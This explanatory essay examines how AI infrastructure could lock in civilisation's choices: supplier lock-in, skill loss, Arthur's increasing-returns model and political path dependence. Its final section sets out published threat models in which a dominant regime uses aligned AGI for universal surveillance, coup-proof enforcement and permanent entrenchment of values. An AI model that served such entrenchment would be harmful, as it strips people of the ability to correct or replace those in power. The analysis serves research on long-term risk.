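# How soon AI infrastructure could lock in civilisation: years to decades, or centuries

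## What is being timed: onset, duration and the thing locked in

Lock-in is a sharp fall in the range of long-run outcomes that remain likely. Economists of technology used the word earlier for a product or standard so widespread that changing course becomes extremely difficult. Writers on the long-term future apply it to whole civilisations, and ask whether artificial intelligence could fix who governs, or by which values, for a very long time. Both uses apply to AI infrastructure, meaning the chips, data centres, power supply, models, software and operating institutions through which AI services reach people. A society that comes to depend on this infrastructure may at some point lose the practical ability to reverse the arrangement. Some writers expect this to happen within years or decades, while others expect it to take centuries or never happen. They disagree partly because they are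 timing different things.

A hypothetical hospital network buys an AI triage service in 2026. The service ranks patients by urgency, using their symptoms and vital signs on arrival. For two years the nurses also keep up the old manual procedure. Then the network drops that procedure and stops teaching it to new staff. In 2036 the vendor doubles its price and the board wants to leave, but by then most of the triage nurses have never ranked patients without the service.

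Onset is the time from now until an arrangement becomes very hard to reverse. The network could have left at little expense in 2027 and at some expense in 2030, but by about 2034 leaving would endanger patients, so the onset is roughly eight years. Duration is how long the arrangement lasts once it is hard to reverse. With the same onset, the duration would be five years if the network finishes retraining its nurses in 2039, but could be several decades if nobody in the region can still teach the manual procedure.

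The board also faces two separate obstacles. Supplier lock-in means that moving from one AI provider or technology to another is difficult. Here, the patient records are in the vendor's format, the ambulance service's software connects to the vendor's system, and the contract carries an exit fee. A rival with a good conversion tool might remove these barriers in a year. Functional dependence means that an essential activity cannot continue without AI. Changing vendors doesn't fix this, so the network needs fallback capacity, meaning the people, skills, records and equipment to continue triage without AI. A hospital that runs one manual shift a week under a ten-year exclusive contract has only supplier lock-in, while one that can choose among five interchangeable services but cannot triage by hand has only functional dependence.

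Electricity is a large-scale case of functional dependence. No hospital could give up power, even though most could switch suppliers. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that trying to eliminate electricity now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life by disrupting healthcare and international trade. They call such a change "practically irreversible", meaning that no group could undo it, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. The hospital network's dependence falls well short of that standard as long as other hospitals still triage by hand and could lend it teachers. A whole country's health system with the same dependence would come much closer.

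### Rival definitions

The research organisation Forethought's paper *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives a much-used definition of lock-in for civilisations. The paper discusses what artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make permanent, and defines AGI as AI that can perform all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It says a feature of the long-run future locks in at a given time if there is notable uncertainty before that time about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and much less uncertainty afterwards, when only a much narrower set of possibilities still has a non-trivial probability.

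Suppose that four forms of world government each have a 25% chance of prevailing, and that the outcome of a war raises the chance of one of them to 97%. Lock-in happens when the war ends, even if that form of government takes another century to arrive. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and still treats the weather, or the DNA of future people, as random. Human extinction counts as a lock-in event under this definition. Lock-in also occurs if space colonists scatter in so many directions that global coordination becomes permanently infeasible, even though the colonies might keep changing for ever.

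Another approach defines lock-in by what people are able to do. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord wrote of key aspects of civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues reject this wording because it requires deciding whose abilities count. If a government builds AI systems that prefer to leave a constitution alone, it is unclear whether those systems are unable to change it or merely unwilling. The group concedes that its own definition does not distinguish a rash decision to fix today's best guess from the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long time and remains open to argument.

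The ability to leave is still the more natural test of lock-in for equipment and services. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, describes lock-in as a stricter form of path dependency in which a past choice puts the alternatives out of reach. The hospital board would see its problem this way, because it cares about whether it can leave and not about long-run uncertainty over the future of triage.

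William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, calls the definition by Finnveden and colleagues the best he knows and yet prefers to do without the word. His essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) answers the objection that the effects of present actions "wash out" over long enough periods. An effect escapes the objection if it meets three conditions:

- It is path-dependent, meaning that it could easily have failed to occur had history gone another way.
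- It is extremely persistent, and can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, on the assumption that this lifetime is long.
- It predictably changes the expected value of the future, even the very distant future.

Worldwide reliance on AI triage that lasted three centuries and then died out might meet the condition of path dependence, but it would not count as persistent if civilisation went on for a million years.

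MacAskill finds the term "lock-in" awkward because it suggests a state that society cannot escape. That would exclude rulers who could change their minds at any time but never do, which he regards as one of the central cases. Defining a locked-in state as one that very probably persists does not help much either. A pleasant, ordinary utopia that survived for thousands of years might qualify, though few people would call it locked in, while a society stuck in endless cycles of boom and bust might not, because its condition keeps changing. He concludes that lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no sharp boundary. In a footnote to the version in Forethought's *Better Futures*, which collects the essay and its companions, he adds that the term caused a lot of confusion while he was drafting and can lead people to underestimate what they could achieve by changing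 civilisation's trajectory.

Formation Research, an organisation that works on the risks of lock-in, defines lock-in as a feature of the world staying stable, within reasonable error bounds, for centuries, millennia or more. Its examples include the Great Wall of China and the pyramids of Giza. Neither is an obvious case for Finnveden and colleagues, who look for a moment when an open question about the long run was settled. Under Formation Research's definition, nobody can confirm that AI infrastructure has locked in until centuries have passed. Finnveden and colleagues test for a fall in uncertainty, so an observer can claim lock-in on the day it happens, but the claim is a forecast and may turn out wrong.

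### Two meanings of "centuries"

"Centuries" can describe a slow onset or a long duration, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose someone predicts in 2026 that an arrangement will lock in within 20 years and stay locked in for 500. Exit would become very hard by 2046, and the arrangement would end by 2546. This prediction contradicts the view that AI infrastructure will take centuries to become irreversible, but is compatible with the view that the result would last for centuries. It is also possible that AI services could stay loose and replaceable for 300 years, then lock into a rigid arrangement that collapses after 30.

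A convenient way to express duration is a hazard rate, the chance per year that an arrangement ends, given that it has lasted so far. At a constant hazard rate of 2% the average duration is 50 years, and at 0.2% it is 500 years. The hazard rate does not show when the arrangement became hard to reverse.

Writers also differ on how long an arrangement must last to count as lock-in. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, uses "lock-in" for a world in which key features of society, such as who holds power or which ideologies dominate, stay fixed indefinitely, "plausibly for billions of years". He classes change over decades, centuries or millennia as "dynamism". The arrangement that ended in 2546 would therefore count as lock-in for Formation Research but as dynamism for Karnofsky. He still thinks the onset could be short, since even a few years under a society that wanted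 lock-in might be enough to make it indefinite.

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) claim that reliance on AI has a short onset and a long duration. Their mathematical model tracks human capability and the share of work that people delegate to AI. In the model, practice builds on whatever capability is left, so a population that has lost nearly all of a skill relearns it very slowly. They conclude that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. This estimate comes from the equations, and they acknowledge that current evidence supports the model's rates of skill decay but not its structural predictions, such as a threshold beyond which capability collapses. In their sensitivity test, recovery takes 77.8 units of model time when almost no capacity to relearn survives, and 28 units when a good deal does. Training programmes,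 manuals and apprenticeships could therefore shorten the duration even if they did not delay the onset.

Duration can also grow in stages. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a dominant group need not secure permanent stability at the start. It might first make itself stable enough to last a few decades, then use that time to extend its expected life to a few hundred years. MacAskill calls the same process "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the leaders of a world government secure their position for 10 years, use that time to secure 20 more, and then another 40. Two more periods, each twice as long as the one before, would bring the total to 310 years.

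This makes the onset hard to date. MacAskill notes that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the means to hold power for long. He even allows that the founders of the United States might have passed such a point, if the country wins the race to superintelligence and AI-enforced institutions then carry their liberal values forward. The onset would then date to the eighteenth century, and historians could recognise it only in hindsight.

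### Four things that could lock in

Forecasters also have to specify what gets locked in. There are at least four candidates: a supplier, reliance on AI as such, a distribution of power, and a set of values.

A supplier can lock in a customer within a single contract. Increasing returns, where a technology becomes more worth adopting as more people adopt it, can extend that lock-in across an industry. But it may also end quickly, through a new tender, a regulator's rule on data portability, or a bankruptcy.

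A country can become more reliant on AI even as it changes suppliers. It might replace its main provider every three years and still find, after thirty, that no hospital, bank or tax office could work without one. The onset of this kind of lock-in depends on how quickly skills decay and the people who have them retire. Competition between providers does not delay it, and may hasten it by making AI services cheaper.

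Neither kind of dependence determines who holds power. A society could be unable to function without AI and still change its government at elections. A distribution of power locks in when those who hold power, whether one state, one company or a balance among several, become very unlikely to lose it. Even then, the future may stay open in other respects. MacAskill notes that a global dictator could in principle cede power later, or reflect at length and change course, although he expects most dictators to entrench themselves and to reflect less than people who must face open debate.

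Finnveden and colleagues are most concerned with the lock-in of values. They say global value lock-in happens when all powerful actors come to hold values from a much smaller set than was possible before, and none is likely to adopt values from outside that set. They use the term for lock-in that lasts at least millions of years. MacAskill thinks the persistence of values matters much more than the survival of any particular person or regime, and that institutions run by AGI could make values persist.

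*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models how beliefs can become entrenched in a group of people and AI systems that revise their estimates of a quantity partly out of trust in one another. The critical threshold is (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1, where *N* is the number of agents and λ₁ and λ₂ are two degrees of mutual trust between people and AI. In simulations with the product at 0.9, collective belief converged towards the truth, but at 1.1 it converged on a false value in all 15 runs. The model is simple and gives no dates. In the model, the onset of lock-in depends on trust and the number of agents, with no role for contracts, chips or lost skills.

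The four can also happen one after another, with long gaps between them. A ruling group might first secure its position and only later fix particular laws. Finnveden and colleagues imagine people making society very stable in general, then taking hundreds of years to decide which values to keep, with no sharp moment of value lock-in. Reliance on AI could therefore be locked in long before values are.

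AI infrastructure has layers that age at different speeds. Power supply, cooling and buildings form the bottom layer. The buildings hold chips and servers, which run the models, and software connects the models to users. Institutions finance, operate and regulate all of these layers. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that data-centre buildings and power systems stay useful for long periods, while the computing equipment inside can become uncompetitive within a few years. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* cites a McKinsey projection that computing hardware will take about 60% of spending on AI infrastructure over five years, power and cooling 25%, and construction 15%. Institutions can also become difficult to change, and *Expert Assessment* applies the phrase "governance lock-in" to regulators' narrow focus on AI's direct environmental impacts. AlgorithmWatch's *Maybe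 there is no AI bubble* raises the question of path dependence for the thousands of data centres that companies have already built: they could become the foundation of a new type of infrastructure, or decay like disused Olympic stadiums.

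## How dependence on infrastructure narrows later choices

Infrastructure can narrow later choices even when every buyer chooses sensibly, because each purchase changes the options that the next buyer faces. The economist W. Brian Arthur built a simple model of this process in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He found that when technologies improve with adoption, chance events can lock an economy into one that is not necessarily the most efficient. Supply and demand are not enough to predict which technology will win, and ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily dislodge it. The model can also help in thinking about when lock-in begins, although it counts adoptions instead of years.

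### Arthur's model

Suppose hospitals are choosing between two AI triage services. Service A works faster, while service B explains its rankings better. Type R hospitals prefer A and type S hospitals prefer B. The hospitals choose one at a time, and the next to choose is always equally likely to be either type. Each hospital buys whichever service offers it the higher payoff at the time, and keeps that service for good.

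The payoff consists of the value that the hospital would place on the service if nobody else used it, plus a bonus for each earlier adopter. The bonus might come from faults that earlier users found, or from a larger supply of nurses who know the service. A guide to the model, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, sets out the payoffs in this form, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters:

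| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| Type S | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Because type R prefers A, a_R is larger than b_R. Because type S prefers B, b_S is larger than a_S. The bonus per earlier adopter is r for type R and s for type S. A type S hospital buys A against its own preference when

a_S + s·n_A > b_S + s·n_B

Subtracting a_S and s·n_B from both sides, then dividing by s, gives

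n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S)/s

The left side is A's lead in adopters. The right side is the strength of type S's preference for B, divided by the bonus per adopter. Once the lead passes this threshold, both types buy A and every purchase lengthens the lead, so no later hospital has a reason to buy B. B has a similar threshold, beyond which type R hospitals also buy B. Between the thresholds, the lead rises by one when a type R hospital arrives and falls by one when a type S hospital does, like a running tally of coin tosses. If adopters keep arriving, the lead eventually reaches one of the thresholds.

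The result depends on the bonus being positive and lasting. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the paper, also covers the opposite case, diminishing returns. In that case, newcomers switch to whichever technology is behind, and the market settles near an even split. One of his examples is hydroelectric power, because the good dam sites run out. AI services could show both effects if wider use improved them but also drove up the price of chips and electricity. Arthur adds that even if returns rise at first, two technologies can share a market when the gains from experience run out.

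### From adoptions to years

The numbers in this example are invented and are not estimates for AI. Suppose type S hospitals value B 4 points above A, and each earlier adopter of a system adds 0.1 points to its value. Type S hospitals will then buy A only once it leads by about 4/0.1 = 40 adopters. Suppose type R hospitals prefer A just as strongly, so they will buy B only once it has the same lead.

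Reaching a lead of 40 takes far more than 40 purchases, because purchases by one type of buyer offset purchases by the other. The lead, in either direction, is typically about 10 after 100 random arrivals, 20 after 400 and 40 after 1,600. A standard result on random walks is that the average number of adoptions before lock-in equals the square of the lead needed, here 40² = 1,600.

Doubling the bonus to 0.2 halves the lead needed and cuts the average to 400 adoptions. Uneven demand has a larger effect. If 60% of arriving hospitals prefer A, A's lead grows by about 20 per 100 arrivals and reaches 40 after about 200.

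| Illustration | Lead needed | Average adoptions | At 100 a year | At 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 0.1, equal demand | about 40 | about 1,600 | 16 years | 1.6 years |
| Bonus of 0.2, equal demand | about 20 | about 400 | 4 years | 5 months |
| Bonus of 0.1, 60% prefer A | about 40 | about 200 | 2 years | 10 weeks |

In this model, lock-in begins after a certain number of adoptions, so faster adoption brings it sooner. If adoption is ten times faster, lock-in begins after 1.6 years instead of 16, with the same technology and preferences.

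The time to lock-in varies widely around these averages. With equal demand and a threshold of 40, half of all runs lock in within about 1,200 adoptions, while one in ten takes more than 3,300. In a country with only 1,000 hospitals, nearly six runs in ten would run out of buyers before either service locked in. If A begins 20 adopters ahead, it wins three times out of four, and lock-in takes an average of 1,200 further adoptions.

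Faster adoption also leaves less time to intervene. When A leads by 60, the bonus is worth 6 points to a type S hospital, so a subsidy of just over 2 points would win that hospital back for B. At a lead of 200, the subsidy would have to exceed 16 points. Once the market is locked in, A's lead grows from 60 to 200 in 17 months at 100 adoptions a year, and in less than two months at 1,000. Arthur warns that governments have little room for a middle course, because small subsidies fail to revive the excluded technology and large ones can drive out the dominant one.

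The model cannot estimate how long lock-in would last because it assumes that its thresholds are permanent. This makes the hazard rate after lock-in zero whatever the inputs.

### Why leaving gets harder

The single bonus in the model stands in for several mechanisms, which work at different speeds. Some of them fade with time.

Sunk cost is the simplest way that existing infrastructure narrows later choices. An owner compares the cost of running its present equipment with the full cost of a replacement. Suppose an old system costs 70 a year to run, while a better one would cost 50 a year to run and another 30 a year to buy and install. The owner saves 10 a year by keeping the old system. Once that system wears out, buying and installing another of the same kind would also cost 30 a year. The old kind would then cost 100 a year in total and the better one 80, so the owner switches. Sunk cost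 alone therefore delays a switch only until the existing equipment wears out.

Complementary investments can extend the delay. A hospital that buys a triage service may also buy bed-planning software that reads the service's output, and sign an insurance contract that relies on its reports. When the hospital replaces the bed-planning software in year six, it picks a product that fits the triage service. When the triage contract ends in year eight, the hospital renews it to suit the bed-planning software. Because the products and contracts never all come up for renewal in the same year, the arrangement can last longer than any of them.

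In the case Arthur considers most common in practice, a technology suits the conditions of its day, but by the time conditions change, users and supporting machinery have adapted to it. His examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the American colour television system. Software production may now be developing similar dependencies. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Ina Schieferdecker (2026) describes how AI agents increasingly plan, write and test code, using specifications, tests and logs as working material. She expects this to create new path dependencies and make control over the conditions of software production strategically important.

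With standards, the bonus comes from compatibility. The EH.net article *Path Dependence* notes that a track gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of the connecting railways use it. The payoff from a standard depends on future adopters as well as past ones, so expectations can be self-fulfilling. If every ambulance service believes that A's data format will prevail, each buys equipment that reads it, and A prevails. Arthur concludes that even rational expectations about later adopters can make lock-in more likely. The outcome may then be settled before most adoptions have taken place.

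The need to retrain also ties people to a system. In Arthur's account of the typewriter, employers bought machines with the QWERTY layout, typists learned it and teachers taught it, so each group had a reason to follow the others. Similarly, a nursing school would train students on the triage service that local hospitals use, and the hospitals would favour the service that its graduates know. Switching systems becomes more expensive as more people are trained on the current one.

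Meanwhile, the rejected alternative stops improving. Arthur cites engineering studies suggesting that steam cars, if properly developed, might have been better than petrol cars. Petrol gained its decisive edge between 1896 and 1898, when one or two designs temporarily outperformed the steam cars of the day and large manufacturers switched to petrol. A later comparison of the two is between a refined technology and a neglected one. The payoff table understates this problem because B's payoff never falls, whereas manual triage would get worse with disuse.

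### Interests that form around a system

People who gain from a system also have reasons to defend it politically. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) argues that politics is especially prone to increasing returns, in which each step along a path makes it harder to leave. He points to four features: collective action is important in politics, formal institutions are central to it and resist change, people can use political authority to magnify inequalities of power, and many political processes and outcomes are ambiguous.

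All four could affect a region that relies on AI triage. No hospital can change the region's emergency rules alone. A safety law that assumes hospitals use AI rankings stays in force until a legislature repeals it. The vendor and hospitals that have closed their courses in manual triage can lobby to make AI triage compulsory. If waiting times rise, voters cannot easily tell whether to blame the software, staffing or winter demand. Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008) repeats the economist Douglass North's remark that where institutions reward piracy, people invest in becoming good pirates, which describes how interests like those of the vendor and hospitals grow.

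Pierson uses an urn holding one red ball and one black to show how much early events matter. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The first draw moves one colour's share from 50% to 67%. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, a draw moves the share by no more than a tenth of a percentage point. The mixture eventually settles, at anything from almost all red to almost all black. Political commitments might narrow a society's choices gradually in the same way, with no point at which one option suddenly wins.

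Francisco Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, applies this argument to AI and warns that governance may respond too slowly to shape the technology's path before it locks in. He considers a system infrastructure when others organise their practices around it, they need access to it to take part, and replacing it would cause serious disruption. The triage service would meet this description well before the last manually trained nurse retired. Herrera's framework is conceptual, and he does not test how far any AI system has become infrastructure in this sense.

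### When delegation lowers quality

In the model of 1989, technologies improve with use. Angjelin Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, considers the possibility that mass delegation to AI makes results worse while people go on delegating. The payoff from delegating becomes

U_A(n_A) = P_A(n_A)/C_A + r·n_A

Here P_A is the quality of the outcome, C_A is the effort it takes, and r is the gain from each other user who makes the same choice. Delegation appeals at first because it reduces C_A. The model then assumes that P_A falls as adoption (n_A) rises, because undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to judge what the AI produces. In the paper's formula, quality falls at every level of adoption, but in its text, quality can rise at first and decline only beyond a threshold.

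A made-up example shows how people could stay in a deteriorating arrangement. Quality starts at 10 and falls by 0.05 with each user, effort is 1, and r, the gain per user from doing as others do, is 0.1. With 100 users, quality has halved to 5, but the payoff has risen from 10 to 15 because the gain from doing as others do is now 10, which exceeds the 5 lost in quality. If quality fell by 0.15 per user instead, the payoff would drop to 5 and people would have a reason to stop. The result depends on whether quality falls faster with each user than the gain from doing as others do rises, and the paper estimates neither rate.

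Hila uses the term "delegation lock-in" for when careful users start delegating because checking puts them at a disadvantage once most others have stopped. For example, a nurse who checks every AI ranking sees fewer patients, and she cannot keep checking if the hospital sets its staffing levels on the assumption that nobody does.

The paper treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does best by delegating whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if all verified. But the payoff equation also fits a coordination problem, in which people willingly verify as long as enough others do. The equation gives only the payoff from delegating, and telling the two apart would also require the payoff from verifying. The difference affects how hard it would be to stop delegating. A shared announcement can solve a coordination problem, but a prisoner's dilemma calls for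 audits and penalties because each user would gain by breaking a promise to verify.

Hila does not present lock-in as inevitable. A minority of users who keep verifying outputs could prevent everyone else from converging on delegation, institutions could require records of where each output came from, and accumulated undetected errors could break the arrangement from within. The paper includes no data or simulation, so it leaves open whether quality falls with adoption, at what point the decline would begin, and how many years any of this would take.

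### Costly to leave, inefficient, or irreversible

An arrangement can be expensive to leave without being a mistake. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), accuse the literature of blurring this distinction, and sort path dependence into three degrees:

- First-degree: an early choice is costly to leave, but it was no worse than the alternatives. A factory's power system may bind the owner for decades, and the owner may have foreseen this when choosing it.
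- Second-degree: the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- Third-degree: the outcome is inefficient and people could have avoided it, because a better option was both known and feasible.

They regard only third-degree path dependence as a market failure. A firm that keeps its old machines because of sunk cost is an example of first-degree path dependence. A hospital network that would have to spend 10 million retraining nurses to save 6 million in fees might be another. The network has a strong reason to stay, so staying is not an error, but it could still leave if it were willing to pay.

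Liebowitz and Margolis argue that third-degree cases should be rare, because somebody would have to know that B is better and yet fail to profit from it. They use an example from Arthur in which the first adopter gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, although B's payoff grows faster. Buyers who consider only the current payoff all choose A. But if A and B are towns competing for firms, each with a single landowner, B's landowner could pay the first firms to come and recover the money in rent from later ones. If 100 firms are expected, A's landowner could profitably spend up to 1,450 on these payments and B's up to 2,090, so B can outbid A. Owners of technologies can also subsidise early adopters and recover the money later, through patents, copyrights or control of key inputs.

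The original model rules this out by assuming that technologies are open to all and that nobody can set their price. Commercial AI services have owners, and some of these owners can afford to subsidise early customers, so the objection is a serious one against predictions of permanent supplier lock-in.

The early lead in video recorders did not last. According to Liebowitz and Margolis, Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS machines went on sale in the United States in the summer of 1977 with a longer recording time, and outsold Betamax within months. The larger VHS cassette held more tape, which allowed a better combination of picture quality and playing time. The guide to Arthur's model instead presents VHS as an inferior format that locked in.

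Foresight can create lock-in as well as prevent it. Klein (2010), in *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency*, quotes a review of a history of railway gauges, which found that the people involved understood the feedback and tried to lock in the gauge they preferred. An AI company that subsidises early customers may be helping the better product win or giving a worse one a lead. The subsidy also reflects only the money the company can collect from customers. If a region loses its last manually trained triage nurses, that loss does not appear in any supplier's accounts.

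The objection is even weaker against functional dependence. Nobody holds a patent on manual triage, so no owner would profit by paying hospitals to maintain it. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) find that claims of lock-in to inferior options lack empirical support, but they limit this finding to private markets and acknowledge that outside markets "less is known". Public hospitals, regulators and armies fall largely outside private markets.

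### Switching together

In Arthur's model, adopters choose only once. Real hospitals can choose again whenever a contract ends, but they remain locked in if each decides alone.

Suppose that 70 hospitals use service A and 20 use service B, and that each service's bonus is now 0.1 points per current user. Thirty of A's users value B 4 points more than A before the bonus. If we set A's value to them without the bonus at zero, each gets 7 points by staying. A hospital that moved alone would get 4 + 2.1 = 6.1, so it stays. If all 30 moved together, B would have 50 users and each mover would get 4 + 5 = 9. Even a group of 11 would gain slightly by moving, since each would get 4 + 3.1 = 7.1.

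A regional health authority could arrange this with a joint tender, or B's owner could offer a discount that takes effect only when enough hospitals sign. Arthur uses the example of an island where everyone drives on the same side of the road. Small incentives to individual drivers would not change the side, but a government could set a date for everyone to switch. His result holds only when people choose separately.

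That does not make every coordinated switch worthwhile. In the example, the 30 movers gain 2 points each and B's 20 existing users gain 3 each, but the 40 hospitals left with A lose 3 each. The gains and losses both total 120, so the hospitals as a group are no better off for having reversed the arrangement.

Coordination also fails if the alternative has decayed too far. Suppose B is manual triage instead of a rival service, and lost skill has turned its 4-point advantage into a 2-point disadvantage for every hospital. If all 70 moved at once, B would have 90 users and each mover would get −2 + 9 = 7, the same as before. The hospitals would first have to find teachers and rebuild the skill, and keep the AI service running while they did so.

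## The case for decades: AI that enforces institutions

The case for lock-in beginning within decades is largely that somebody could use AI to stop others from reversing course. Hospitals that depend on AI triage, for example, could otherwise give it up by retraining their nurses and switching together. Finnveden and colleagues argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their argument is mostly about how long lock-in could last. MacAskill argues that it could begin soon, because explosive technological progress could bring the necessary tools within years or decades.

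### Storing, pursuing and defending a goal

Finnveden and colleagues think civilisation could settle into many different stable forms, and that which one would depend on early events. They support this by claiming that a society with AGI could store values without error, pursue them competently, and protect the institutions that do so from disruption. They reject the idea that extinction, evolution or moral progress has already determined how the long-run future will go, and they doubt that it will stay unpredictable for ever.

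The founders of institutions have so far had to rely on writing, which leaves out most of what they thought. Nobody can find out how the Bible's writers would have judged a new technology. With AGI, an institution could preserve a mind and consult it, perhaps an emulation of a founder's brain or an AI that had questioned the founders at length about how to apply their rules. The institution's goal could be to ban certain weapons, guarantee democratic decisions or maintain reverence for a particular religion.

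Digital records decay too, but redundancy can correct the errors. In a forum discussion of the paper, Finnveden estimated what it would take to keep data intact for a billion years. He assumed that each bit of computer memory has about a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping each day, which gives an unprotected bit about a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years. If the system stores five copies of every bit and resets all five to the majority value each day, a petabyte (a million gigabytes) has about a 99.99% chance of surviving that long without an error. Keeping five such archives in different places, to guard against earthquakes and accidents, requires 25 times the original storage in total. Somebody must also supply electricity and replace worn-out hardware throughout.

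Even if an institution's goal is stored accurately, somebody has to act on it, and human officials have desires of their own. Finnveden and colleagues think that developers could eventually make AI more dependable than people by designing it to pursue a single aim, testing it in many simulated crises and reading its internal computations. They call an AI aligned if it works competently towards the institution's goal and departs from it only by accident.

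Even an aligned AI might drift, because it has to learn about a changing world. If its values are tied to its other habits of thought, as human values seem to be, new experience could alter them. Suppose an AI assigned to protect elections proposes, after twenty years, to postpone one. The institution could start several unused copies of the original AI, describe the proposal to each in a different way, and follow the majority. It could also regularly reset its working systems to a tested state and have less experienced copies supervise them. As a last resort, it could ban any inquiry that destabilised its AI, and halt progress in philosophy or even technology.

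The paper's argument about protection against disruption assumes a dominant institution, meaning one with uncontested military and economic power. Such an institution could keep copies of its AI and records all over the Earth, so only a global catastrophe would destroy them. The paper cites Ord's estimate that natural disasters carry an existential risk of about 1 in 10,000 this century. Even an impact or eruption whose dust blocked the sun for years would not stop an AI civilisation that ran on nuclear power.

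Human opponents would face loyal AI systems that vastly outnumbered them. Finnveden and colleagues consider the extreme case of one AI watching each person constantly. They note that renting eight A100 chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain, cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person for a year would cost $87,600, more than most people earn. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, and another decade of such decline would reduce the annual cost to between about $300 and $14,600. The institution might need far less surveillance. It would have to stop rivals from building comparable military power or escaping into space, but with loyal AI enforcers it could probably ignore hostile opinions.

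The group considers its arguments about storage and defence solid. It is less sure about alignment and drift, because it cannot show that it has identified every source of drift. It is most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a society could achieve that by stagnating. It thinks it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, leaving aside encounters with aliens.

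### Why earlier regimes fell

No past government has lasted nearly that long, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that the causes of past instability could disappear. They discuss four causes: foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological and social change, and internal rebellion.

Foreign enemies have ended some regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the Second World War, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish conquistadors and their local allies invaded. Foreigners can also unsettle a state by example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. A world government would face neither threat. Finnveden and colleagues point out that such a government has been technologically feasible only for a short time, so its absence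 so far is weak evidence about the future.

Rulers also age and die, and their successors may want something different. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Anders Sandberg estimates that without ageing the average dictator would hold power for only four more years. If Sandberg is right, ending ageing would do little to keep regimes stable unless the other causes of instability also disappeared. Medicine might one day end ageing in people, and AI systems would not age at all. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AGI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it.

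New technologies can favour new values. Agriculture brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. This kind of change would stop at technological maturity, when society has invented every major technology. It could also stop earlier, if one coalition became so dominant that no invention would let a weaker group overtake it.

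Coups and revolutions often succeed because soldiers or police join in, or decline to intervene. If loyal AI did their work, there would be nobody to defect. A general strike would also lose its power, because the regime would rely on AI instead of the strikers for its energy and goods, and aligned AI cannot go on strike. A population might still rise up without help from inside the regime, but a sufficiently superior force would defeat it.

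Much of this reply depends on the regime being dominant. A regime with loyal AGI would solve the problems of disloyal staff and ageing, but if it had powerful neighbours, it could still lose a war or fall behind a rival's inventions.

### A constitution enforced by AGI

MacAskill describes how a global hegemon, which could be a country, a company, an alliance or a world government, might make a constitution permanent:

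- It aligns an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
- It gives the AGI the power to do so. The AGI might run the country itself. Alternatively, all military and police robots might obey the constitution, defer to the AGI in disputes, and stop anyone from building robots that do not.
- It stores copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in several places.
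- It reloads the original AGI from time to time, to check that the working versions have kept their goals as they learn.

He compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Suppose such a constitution required every hospital to use the government's triage AI. A health authority that organised hospitals to return to manual triage would be breaking the law, and the AGI would detect the attempt and stop it. The hospitals could not stop using the triage AI even if they all wanted to and had enough trained nurses.

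A single country could do the same within its own borders. The result would last indefinitely if that country later became globally dominant or kept a stable share of world power. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty if both built their military and police AI to obey it and each could verify what the other had built.

MacAskill also describes routes to lock-in that need no enforcement. Rulers might design AI citizens, and perhaps human children, to share their values, which would make surveillance unnecessary. People might alter their own minds so that no evidence could shake their religion. Groups that settled other star systems might hold them indefinitely, if defending a star system proved much easier than attacking one.

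### Why the onset might be short

Even if such institutions are feasible, they might not appear soon. Finnveden and colleagues do not claim that AGI would make them feasible immediately, and Finnveden expects them to become feasible only after the world has become "extremely strange". The paper does argue that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. But if that chance were 0.1%, the average wait would be 1,000 years.

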